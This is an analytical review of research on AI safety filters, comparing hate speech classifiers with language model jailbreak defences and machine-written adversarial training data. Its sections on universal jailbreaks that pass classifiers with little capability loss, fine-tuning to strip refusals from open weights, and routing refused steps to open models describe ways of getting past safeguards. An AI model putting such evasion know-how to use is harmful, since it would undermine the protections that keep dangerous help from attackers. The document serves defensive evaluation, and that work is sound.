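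Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess the safety of its own conversations after each response, a check that doesn't depend on stopping an answer in time. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared these assessments with those of a stronger classifier. At a 1% false alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones. The check covers many kinds of misuse besides weapons, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

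## The case that filters learn the attacks they were shown

Sceptics accept that retraining fixes the failures developers have collected. They object that those failures are only a sample, shaped by who happened to attack and what those people thought of, and that the next kind of failure lies outside it. On this view, a fall in attackers' success rate over several rounds shows that the classifier is catching up with one group of attackers, but is weak evidence of how it would perform against a different group.

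Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe most filters as trained once and then frozen, which leaves them "perpetually a step behind". They distinguish between new forms, which disguise a familiar harm in a way the filter has not seen, and new content, which is ordinary-looking text about a harm the filter was not trained to recognise, such as a request for help with illegal gambling. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, a Chinese company whose filter their system updates, so they have a commercial reason to stress the problem. The distinction is still useful, because a filter may cope with one kind of gap and not the other.

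If the sceptics are right, a classifier should do well on data like its training data and badly on anything else. Retraining it against one kind of attack should also do little to protect it against another. Hate speech researchers have tested the first prediction more thoroughly than the second.

### Hate speech classifiers on unfamiliar data

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt classifiers from earlier papers and tested six of them on four datasets, one of Wikipedia comments and three of tweets. Each classifier had a macro F1 between 0.70 and 0.86 on the dataset it was trained on, and between 0.11 and 0.51 on the others.

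About 12% of the Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, so a program that flagged every comment would score about 0.11, and one that flagged none would score about 0.47. The four classifiers trained on tweets scored between 0.11 and 0.23 on these comments, worse than flagging none, which suggests that they flagged far too many of them.

When the researchers retrained each type of classifier on each dataset, all the types did about equally well, so the data mattered more than the design. But the datasets also had different targets. One covered personal attacks, another racism and sexism, and a third hatred of refugees and Muslims. A classifier trained to find racism isn't trained to flag every personal insult, so part of the drop comes from this difference in targets.

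Gröndahl and colleagues then tried six types of automatic edit that keep a hateful message readable, and retrained the classifiers on edited examples. One classifier that processed text word by word started with an F1 of 0.70 on hateful tweets. Five of the edits cut this to between 0.15 and 0.42, and retraining brought it back to between 0.64 and 0.71. The sixth cut it to zero, and retraining raised it to only 0.02. Classifiers that processed text character by character recovered completely from the same edit. The first classifier therefore failed to recover because of how it processed text, which more examples of the attack could not change.

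Gröndahl and colleagues tested each retrained classifier only on the kind of edit it had trained on, so even the good recoveries don't show whether the training helped against anything else. Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024) came closer to testing this in *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*. A classifier from Meta had trained on human-written attacks, including those collected by Dinan and colleagues, but its F1 on unsafe text still fell from 70.5 to 47.2 when they added a kind of meaningless noise it hadn't seen. Their own classifiers, which had trained on similar noise, lost at most 0.2 points.

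These classifiers were tiny by current standards, and today's filters start from language models trained on far more varied text. The exact sizes of the drops therefore don't apply to newer filters, though those filters could still have the same weakness.

### Training on a single round

Vidgen and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each round of their data alone. The results, again in macro F1 out of 100, include evidence for both sides.

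| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 only | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

The top row matches what sceptics would predict. The classifier trained on round 1 was excellent on other round 1 entries but useless on round 3. About half of the round 3 entries were hateful, so guessing at random would score about 50.

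The other rows are harder for sceptics to explain. If classifiers learned only the attacks they were shown, the classifier trained on each round should beat the others on that round's test, but only the round 1 classifier did. The round 2 classifier beat the round 3 classifier on the round 3 test, and the round 4 classifier did worse than the round 2 and round 3 classifiers on the round 4 test.

One likely reason is that the last three rounds contained contrast pairs and round 1 did not. This shared format probably partly explains why the later rounds transferred to each other, but the annotators' instructions changed substantially between those rounds and the scores barely fell.

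In round 2, Vidgen and colleagues found that their classifier did well when the same people had written the training and test entries. When they held out some annotators' work from training, performance "dropped substantially", though they give no figure. The classifier had apparently learned the habits of particular writers as well as the signs of hate. Some annotators had also been reusing sentence templates and changing only the name of the group. This made their entries easy to classify, and the researchers banned the practice.

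They then built every test set so that about half the entries came from people who had written none of the training data. The scores in the table come from these test sets, so overlap between the writers of the training and test data can't fully explain the good results of rounds 2 to 4.

### A fall from 91% to 34%

In November 2025, Young tested ten publicly available safety filters for language models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, but it classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones.

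Young suggests that filters may have become too closely fitted to public tests, possibly because test examples ended up in their training data. This is called benchmark contamination, and it can let a filter score well by memorizing the answers. But Young concedes that the results can't prove this, and there are several other explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the two groups of prompts had very different proportions of harmful text. The public group had 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new group had 135 harmful and 10 harmless. (The paper's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, but its results are consistent with 1,445.) A filter that allowed everything would score 38% on the public group and 7% on the new one, a fall of more than 30 points due only to the difference in proportions.

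Counting only the harmful prompts removes this effect. The last two columns of the table below follow from the paper's accuracy figures. Their ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. Granite Guardian is a family of filters from IBM.

| Filter | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
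| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the newer Granite Guardian still did worse on new attacks after the correction. Llama Guard 3's apparent fall of 26 points disappears, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups. Young's conclusion that every filter did much worse on new attacks is therefore too strong, and the comparison lists only nine of the ten filters.

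The new group is small, but Young puts its margin of error at about 8 points, so chance can't explain a fall of more than 50 points. A larger worry is that one team wrote all the new prompts, choosing styles of attack it expected to work, and most categories contain only ten prompts. Another team's prompts might have produced a much smaller gap, or a larger one.

The wording of each filter's instructions also affected some results. Changing it shifted the accuracy of one version of ShieldGemma by 20.7 points, but Qwen3Guard's by only 1.0, so the fall in Qwen3Guard's accuracy must have another cause.

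The new prompts also differed in kind, since most place a request in a plausible professional or research setting, while many of the public ones ask openly for something harmful. Some of the labels are also debatable. The prompts that Young counts as harmful include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. Few safety policies would forbid answering either, so a filter that allowed them may have been right. Young's annotators agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied the labels consistently.

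Qwen3Guard might therefore have failed because it had memorised public prompts, because it had learned to rely on openly harmful wording, or because its rules differed from Young's. The first two explanations both fit the sceptics' view, but they call for different remedies. Testing the filter on new prompts in the same style as the public ones could tell them apart. It should do worse on the new prompts if it had memorised the public ones, and about as well as before if it relies on openly harmful wording.

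A small generalisation gap is worth little unless the filter also separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. A filter that flagged prompts at random would have no gap, because it would catch the same share of harmful prompts in both groups. Young recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalise, and by that standard the older Granite Guardian is the best of the filters compared, with a gap of only 6.5 points. But it caught about half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

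### What the 2026 evaluations add

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran a larger and more careful test on unfamiliar data. Researchers usually set aside some examples from each dataset for testing and train on the rest, so the classifier has already seen text from the same source. Fomin instead set aside each dataset in turn and trained on all the others. The 18 datasets contained 105,000 texts, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, harmless questions and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads.

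The classifiers were simple probes on a language model's activations, similar to the one in Anthropic's newest design. Fomin measured them by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 under the usual method, which means it ranked fewer than one pair in 200 wrongly. On unfamiliar datasets its AUC was 0.912, or about nine wrong pairs in 100. Across four language models, AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower on unfamiliar datasets than under the usual method.

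The probes had partly learned to recognise where a text came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so the source often determined the label. For example, a probe could learn that anything laid out like an email from the Enron collection is harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because a gap of 12.5 points remained when Fomin looked only at datasets with a reasonable mix of harmful and harmless texts.

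To find the unreliable signals, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. If a feature's weight drops from 2.0 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out, $r_j$ is at most 0.05, and nearly all of the feature's apparent value came from that dataset. By this measure, 28–44% of the most influential features were shortcuts. Standard remedies, including a form of adversarial training, did not close the gap.

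This is good evidence that ordinary tests overstate how well classifiers work. It is weaker evidence that classifiers learn only what they were shown, because an AUC of 0.912 is far above guessing. Fomin also trained these probes for the experiment, and a company that trains on more varied data might get better results.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more dramatic result that deserves less weight. One detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a gap the paper attributes to memorisation. But Fomin lists the same detector among those built specifically for prompt injection. Such a detector has no particular reason to flag a plain request for something harmful, so it may have scored zero because it was designed for a different task. There is also disagreement over whether JailbreakBench counts as unseen, since Young treats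 it as one of the public collections that filters may have memorised.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, think the existing tests are too narrow to settle the matter. They assembled 32,460 human-labelled texts across 15 harmful categories and found that a single filter struggles to learn the different boundaries that different threats require. They instead send each text to a specialist filter, and report that this approach generalises better to data from outside the collection. If this holds up, part of the weakness that sceptics describe comes from using one filter for too many kinds of threat.

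### Attacks kept out of training

The strongest reply to the sceptics comes from a test in which Sharma and colleagues tried machine-written attacks on constitutional classifiers, all aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. They assembled the attacks from published jailbreaking strategies, new strategies found by their own red team, and text transformations. They discarded any attack that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safeguards.

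The test included 5,681 attacks made from components that the developers had not used to vary the training data. The guarded system blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the same language model relying on its safety training alone. The developers limited false alarms when they set the thresholds, so the system could not succeed by blocking everything.

The tested version had trained mostly on data generated from the constitution, including examples reworded in the style of known jailbreaks but no attacks written by a language model. Larger input classifiers also had a smaller performance gap between familiar and held-out attacks. If filters only memorised attacks, there would be no obvious reason for larger ones to generalise better.

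Sharma and colleagues saw the problem that sceptics describe in their early experiments. They fine-tuned language models to stop giving harmful answers to attacks that had succeeded, but the training did not reliably carry over, for instance from ordinary text to code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

It is less clear how new the held-out attacks were. Their components were missing from the training data, but the developers already knew those components from published work and their own red team. Combining known components can produce thousands of attacks from a few ideas. If 5,681 attacks came from 50 components, for example, they would be closer to 50 independent tests than to 5,681. An attack based on a new idea from an outsider would be a harder test.

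The developers also chose the classifiers' thresholds to block as many attacks as possible in this same test set, within the limits on false alarms. This probably raised the result only slightly, because there were only two thresholds to set.

Output classifiers complicate this case because they did better on the held-out set of attacks than on the familiar one. The held-out attacks changed the prompts in unfamiliar ways, but the answers could still resemble the harmful answers in the classifiers' training data. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some of these attacks also made the guarded model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

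This makes the test a poor measure of how well the output classifier handles unfamiliar material. But it also suggests a good answer to part of the sceptics' case. An output classifier can catch an openly harmful answer without recognising a new disguise in the prompt. Anyone trying to get past it has to disguise the answer too, as some of Anthropic's red teamers later did.

That defence works against new forms of attack but not new content. The constitution covered one subject, so by design the filter would let through a dangerous answer on any other subject. The attacks were also chosen before the test, so nobody could study the filter's mistakes and try again. When the public could do that in February 2025, four people got answers to every question.

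### A test that would separate the two views

Fomin draws a distinction that matters here. Testing a filter on unfamiliar data measures how it copes with change, while an adaptive attacker looks for whatever it handles worst. Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences with attacks adapted to each one. A filter could therefore do well on held-out attacks and still fail against a persistent person. A convincing experiment would need both kinds of test:

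1. Sort attacks into families according to the idea behind them, and train on only some of the families. Keep every component of the others out of the training data and out of the choice of threshold.
2. Train a second filter on the same amount of ordinary data, for comparison.
3. Set the thresholds so that both filters flag the same small share of real harmless traffic, such as one message in 1,000.
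4. Measure the misses on each held-out family separately, so that one family with thousands of variants doesn't dominate the result.
5. Give new attackers a fixed number of attempts against each filter, and let them learn from the results.
6. Add the successful attacks to the first filter's training data and the same amount of ordinary data to the second's, retrain both, and repeat with new attackers and new families.

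Supporters of repeated retraining would expect the first filter to miss fewer attacks from unseen families after each round, and new attackers to need more attempts to get past it. Sceptics would expect the filter to improve only on attack families already in its training data.

*Cooking Up Risks* (2026), a paper on dangerous food advice, covers part of this. It trains a filter on three kinds of attack and tests it on five others, using the same 500 harmless questions for familiar and unfamiliar attacks. The harmful questions in the test also differ from those in training, so the filter can't succeed by memorizing them. However, the attacks don't adapt to the filter. Attackers in Anthropic's bounty programmes did adapt, but the programmes compared systems that guarded different models and had different false alarm rates. A bounty programme on filters trained with the *Cooking Up Risks* design,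 all guarding the same model at the same false alarm rate, would come close to the full experiment.

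## The case that guarding a language model is a different problem

Supporters and sceptics of repeated retraining both use hate speech results to predict how well filters for language models will work. A third view is that these results are weak evidence for either side, because the two kinds of filter face different attackers and prevent different harms. This view rests on four claims: disguising a request makes the model's answer worse, causing the most serious harms takes many good answers, the defender controls the system that writes the text, and dangerous technical help is easier to define than hate.

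### Who has to understand the disguise

A disguised hateful post succeeds if other people can understand it, but a disguised request to a language model succeeds only if the model can work out the request and then answer it well.

According to *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023), readers can often understand altered text easily, so it still harms its targets, although this depends on the context and on what the reader already knows. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) measured the effect on both classifiers and readers. When a program replaced words in abusive tweets, the share that five classifiers caught fell by 33 to 69 percentage points. Crowdworkers who were shown 50 of the altered tweets found 70% easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals. They judged that 62% of the altered tweets kept their full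 meaning and another 34% kept part of it. The sample is small, but the changes hurt the classifiers far more than the readers.

Language models can lose much more accuracy when text is disguised. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of disguise on Claude Opus 4, using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

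Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, had already given this loss a name and a way to measure it. Because it is hard to grade instructions for a bomb, they made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, jailbroke them, and checked the answers against known solutions. They defined the tax as

$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_{\text{normal}}-A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}$$

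where $A_{\text{normal}}$ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse and $A_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answered after the jailbreak. By this formula, the two disguises cost Claude Opus 4 56% and 34%. Across the eight types of attack that Nikolić and colleagues tested, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Larger Llama models paid about as much as smaller ones.

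This spread matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose the working attack that least reduces the model's performance. Cunningham and colleagues worried that attackers would find disguises that impair the model less, and later results suggest they were right. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to think, lost 7.7%, and even when jailbroken it beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets.

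This conflicts with the Llama results. One possible explanation is that the tax shrinks only once a model can decode most disguises, which none of the Llama models could do. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models could decode disguises that defeated Haiku. If the trend continues, the tax will be even smaller for newer models.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average loss of accuracy is a poor guide to the loss from attacks that get through. Zhu and colleagues used 25 harmful biology prompts to check which ones did. Some complex disguises passed 52–92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third, which is consistent with the third view. However, one automated attack passed 92–100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Versions of it that were better at evading the classifier did not make the answers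 any worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's accuracy when they argue that the model is safe.

Disguises may still hinder attackers on harder tasks. Across all the models, performance fell by an average of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a set that mostly tests recall. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a task as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

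Disguising a hateful post can also make it harder for some readers to understand. A dog whistle is an expression that sounds innocent to most people but has a hostile meaning for insiders. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers read sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. They could tell whether one was present 66.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they identified the right definition 47.3% of the time. But confusing outsiders is part of the purpose. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) explains that insiders recover the coded meaning while everyone else takes the words literally, which lets the speaker deny any hostility. The readers who miss the meaning weren't the intended audience, so losing them matters less to the writer than losing part of an answer does to someone who disguises a request to a language model.

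### One post or many correct answers

A single hateful post can do harm by itself. If a filter lets 60% of hateful posts through, about six in every ten reach readers, and each of the six can hurt someone. Building a weapon is different because it takes many steps, and one bad answer can ruin the whole attempt. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is

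$$0.6^{10}\approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. The same failure rate that would make a hate speech filter nearly useless could therefore stop almost every attempt at a ten-step process.

That calculation treats a partial answer as worthless. Sharma and colleagues used a more forgiving model, in which a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. They took the performance of their best red teamer as a guide and assumed that an attacker facing the filter gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise. The chance of completing one step is then

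$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$$

For a process with $N$ steps, the chance of success is $0.95^N$ without a filter and $0.77^N$ with one.

| Steps | Chance of success without a filter | Chance of success with a filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8 times |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000 times |

Sharma and colleagues put the reduction for 50 steps at about five orders of magnitude, and stress that the model is only an illustration. The filter has little effect over one step and a very large effect over 50, although it performs the same on each answer.

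The weak point is the assumption that the steps are independent. An attacker who gets past the filter at the first step with a universal jailbreak will probably get past it at the rest. Sharma and colleagues write that such a jailbreak effectively turns the model into one without safeguards. The attacker's chance of completing ten steps is then 60%, not 7%. If $u$ is the probability that an attacker has a universal jailbreak, the overall chance of success is

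$$P=u\times0.95^N+(1-u)\times0.77^N$$

If $u$ is 1%, $P$ for 50 steps is about 0.08%, which is still small but more than 300 times the figure in the table. Almost all of that risk comes from the universal jailbreak. For long processes, then, it makes sense for developers to worry more about universal jailbreaks than about how many individual answers get past the filter. Nobody would judge a hate speech filter that way. Universal jailbreaks do exist, and the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested is one.

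The table's other simplifications err in both directions. Attackers can ask follow-up questions and recover from some mistakes, which makes the filter less effective than the table suggests. But real steps vary in difficulty, and one very hard step can stop an attacker who would manage all the others.

That hard step may have little to do with the model's answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks that model the process of making a virus. About half had only the internet, and the others also had leading language models with the safety classifiers turned off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

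More than nine in ten participants failed even though no classifier blocked their questions, which supports the idea that the length of a process provides some protection. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from using models. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

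Models helped much more when the work stayed on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Participants could use several models and compare their answers, which weakens the many-step argument's claims that novices can't spot a wrong answer and that every step depends on one guarded model. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm.

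Both studies used models from 2025, and today's are considerably better. Together, the studies suggest that language models had already made planning and finding information much easier, while hands-on laboratory work remained hard. If so, a process may have 50 steps on paper but far fewer where a filter could make a difference.

### What the defender can see and control

A social media platform receives finished posts from strangers, but a company that runs a language model also controls the model that writes the text. It can use exchange classifiers to judge answers in context and probes to read the model's internal activity. The internal access seems to matter, since Cunningham and colleagues' probe missed more attacks when it could read fewer of the model's layers. The researchers also suggest letting a classifier's score influence the answer as the model writes it, and training models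 to resist requests to disguise their answers, neither of which a platform can do to a human author.

This control has limits even when the company runs the model itself. The classifier in Zhu and colleagues' test checked the question together with the answer, and the automated attack still got past it.

Platforms have their own advantage because readers report what a filter missed. Rusert and colleagues collected 8.5 million deleted tweets that none of the classifiers they ran had flagged as offensive. Users or moderators had probably reported many of them, so such a collection could provide fresh training data. Rusert and colleagues call this steady human feedback "quite unique" to offensive language.

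The defender's control largely disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights and people run it on their own computers. The user then decides whether to install a filter, and nobody else sees the conversation. The weights still reflect the model's training to refuse, but users can remove it with further training. In the experiments by Nikolić and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers undid a model's refusals, and Zhu and colleagues describe the resulting loss of ability as near zero. The researchers had just trained those refusals into Llama models on harmless subjects, so a developer's own safety training might be harder to undo. But an attacker who removes the refusals no longer needs to disguise requests, and so avoids the jailbreak tax.

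Some protections remain when a model's weights are published. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge it contains from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Sharma and colleagues regard both as useful additions to filters but note that unlearning often leaves some of the knowledge behind and that filtering the training data is less flexible than using a classifier.

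Open models also reduce what a filter on a closed model can achieve. If a closed model refuses three steps out of ten, an attacker can take those three to an open model, so the filter prevents only the help that open models can't give. Someone can also use an open model to write hate speech, but they still have to get it past a large platform's filter to post it there. Weapon instructions don't have to pass a second filter like this, because the attacker can keep them on their own computer.

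### Whether people agree on the label

A filter can't be much more reliable than the labels used to train and test it. Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how much the annotators actually disagreed and $D_e$ is how much they would have disagreed by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If annotators used two labels equally often, for instance, two random labels would differ half the time. An alpha of 0.8 would then mean that two annotators disagreed on 10% of texts, and an alpha of 0.5 that they disagreed on 25%.

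In Vidgen and colleagues' project, annotator agreement on the original entries, measured by alpha, fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Over the same rounds, the share of implicit abuse among hateful entries nearly doubled, and Vidgen and colleagues note that people tend to disagree more about this kind of abuse. They describe the later figures as comparable with other hate speech datasets, one of which had an alpha of 0.45. Some of the classifier's apparent errors in the later rounds may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous texts.

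The calculation of alpha counted a flag as disagreement with the label even when an annotator had flagged the entry because it seemed unrealistic or because they disagreed about the type of hate or its target. Implicit abuse is probably also harder to assign to a type, so some of the fall in alpha may reflect disagreement about the type of hate.

Supporters of the third view expect dangerous technical help to be easier to label than hate speech. The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published for chemical weapons refers to lists of chemicals in an international treaty. Whether a text explains how to produce a listed chemical is closer to a question of fact than whether a joke is hateful.

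The difficulty comes from dual-use science, where the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. A filter can easily confuse the two uses, as Anthropic's did when it wrongly blocked biology questions. Sharma and colleagues' automatic grader had similar trouble telling general science from instructions that would help an attacker. A text near this boundary may need an expert to judge it, and experts may disagree about how much it would help an attacker.

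In both fields, the right label can depend on facts that aren't in the text. A slur can be abuse from one speaker and a reclaimed word from another, and a question about a toxin can come from a doctor or a poisoner. But whether a remark demeans a group is partly a question of values, whereas trials like Hong and colleagues' can in principle measure whether information helps a novice. Such trials are too slow and expensive to run for every borderline answer. To compare the two fields fairly, several biologists or chemists would have to label the same borderline texts independently, so that researchers could calculate alpha as they do for hate speech.

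The third view is therefore most convincing for blatant requests. Direct threats and step-by-step weapon instructions are both fairly easy to label. The hard cases are implied hostility for hate speech classifiers and general science with a dangerous application for language model filters, and an attacker has good reason to move towards them.

### Harms that resemble hate speech

The third view applies poorly to some uses of language models. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to write a cruel message to a former partner. Writing an insult takes little reasoning, so disguising the request in a way that lowers the model's science scores probably won't spoil the message. One message is enough to do harm. The company controls its own model, but the user could get a similar message from a small open model or write one without help. Labeling these messages is also as uncertain as labeling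 hate speech, because a message can be cruel without containing an offensive word. Generated harassment resembles hate speech in all four ways, and so does hateful propaganda written with a language model.

Fraud is similar in some ways. One convincing email can be enough to deceive a victim, and it may look just like a legitimate one. Hacking is somewhere between harassment and weapons. A serious intrusion can take many steps, but an attacker can often run a piece of code and see immediately whether it works. Unreliable answers then hinder the attacker much less than they hinder a novice chemist, who may not discover a mistake until much later.

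General-purpose filters such as Llama Guard cover several of these harms at once. Evidence from hate speech is probably a good guide to how such filters handle abuse, but it is much less useful for judging Anthropic's weapons classifiers, where the main danger is a universal jailbreak.

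## Whether machine-written attacks can replace human attackers

Attacking a filter by hand is slow, expensive and often distressing. Vidgen and colleagues paid the annotators who wrote their 41,000 entries £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 in their first bounty programme, about $20 for each estimated hour of attack. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) instead used language models to write a million training queries for one small filter.

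Whether machines can replace human attackers depends on the job. A developer might want machine-written text to cover every part of a written policy, to find known kinds of attack cheaply, or to discover new kinds. The evidence that it can do the first two is fairly good, but the evidence that it can discover new kinds of attack is thin.

### Writing against a classifier

Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. They intended half to be subtly toxic statements, which keyword searches rarely find, and half to be harmless mentions of the same groups, which classifiers often flag. About 98% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs.

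The researchers started with a few human-written sentences about each group, with harmless ones from news articles and blogs and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They had GPT-3 write more, added its best sentences to the collection and repeated the process. They produced each statement in the dataset by showing GPT-3 five examples and having it continue the list.

Nothing in this procedure makes a statement hard to classify. For 14,174 statements, about 5% of the total, Hartvigsen and colleagues therefore added a classifier to the writing process. Their method, ALICE, chooses each word with a combined score:

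$$\log p(w_{i+1}\mid w_{0:i})\propto\lambda_L\log p_{\text{LM}}(w_{i+1}\mid w_{0:i})+\lambda_C\log p_{\text{CLF}}(w_{0:i+1})$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's probability for the next word, and $p_{\text{CLF}}$ is the classifier's probability for the wrong label, given the text so far. Both weights were 0.5. Suppose one word gets 0.6 from the language model and 0.2 from the classifier, and another gets 0.3 and 0.8. Their combined scores are about 0.35 and 0.49, so the second word ranks higher even though its language model probability is half that of the first. The method looks for misses when it starts from toxic examples and for false alarms when it starts from harmless ones.

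Choosing words that look harmless can make the statement itself harmless. Hartvigsen and colleagues gave the same 125 prompts to GPT-3 with and without ALICE. The ALICE statements fooled the classifier more often (26.4% against 16.8%), but human raters found only 40.3% of those written from toxic prompts to be toxic, compared with 67.7% without ALICE. The one-letter edit to the statement about gardeners failed in the same way, because it turned hostility into a welcome.

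ALICE did better in a larger check of 8,960 statements. Raters found 66.9% of its supposedly toxic statements toxic, compared with 57.9% of the ordinary ones, although the two sets came from different prompts. Among statements that raters found toxic, ALICE's fooled the classifier 59.0% of the time and the ordinary ones 26.9%, so the method does seem to produce examples that are harder to classify.

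These checks also show that the labels are noisy. If the whole dataset resembles the larger sample, raters would dispute about a quarter of its labels, mostly on statements labelled toxic. The paper's abstract says that 94.5% of toxic examples are hate speech, but that figure covers only statements that raters had already judged toxic. Other generators make similar mistakes. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) describes machine imitations of human attacks on hate speech classifiers, including one that should have been hateful but praised the group instead.

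### What the machine-written examples taught

Training on ToxiGen helped despite the noise. The table gives AUC scores for HateBERT, the classifier that ALICE had attacked. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Test texts | Before training on ToxiGen | ALICE statements | Ordinary statements | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts (Social Bias Frames) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Tweets (Implicit Hate Corpus) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
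| Vidgen and colleagues' entries | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The ALICE and ordinary training sets were the same size, and neither was clearly better on the three human-written tests. A second classifier gave a similar result. Writing against a classifier therefore produced harder examples but not noticeably better training data. Training on both sets together worked best, but this doubled the amount of data.

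The last two rows are the most relevant to whether machine-written attacks can replace human ones. After training on both sets, HateBERT scored 0.96 on machine-written statements and 0.66 on entries by people trying to fool a classifier. The second classifier scored 0.93 and 0.54, the latter little better than guessing. Both classifiers and GPT-3 are long out of date, and the datasets define hate somewhat differently, but a gap this large is a good reason not to test a filter only on text from the generator that produced its training data.

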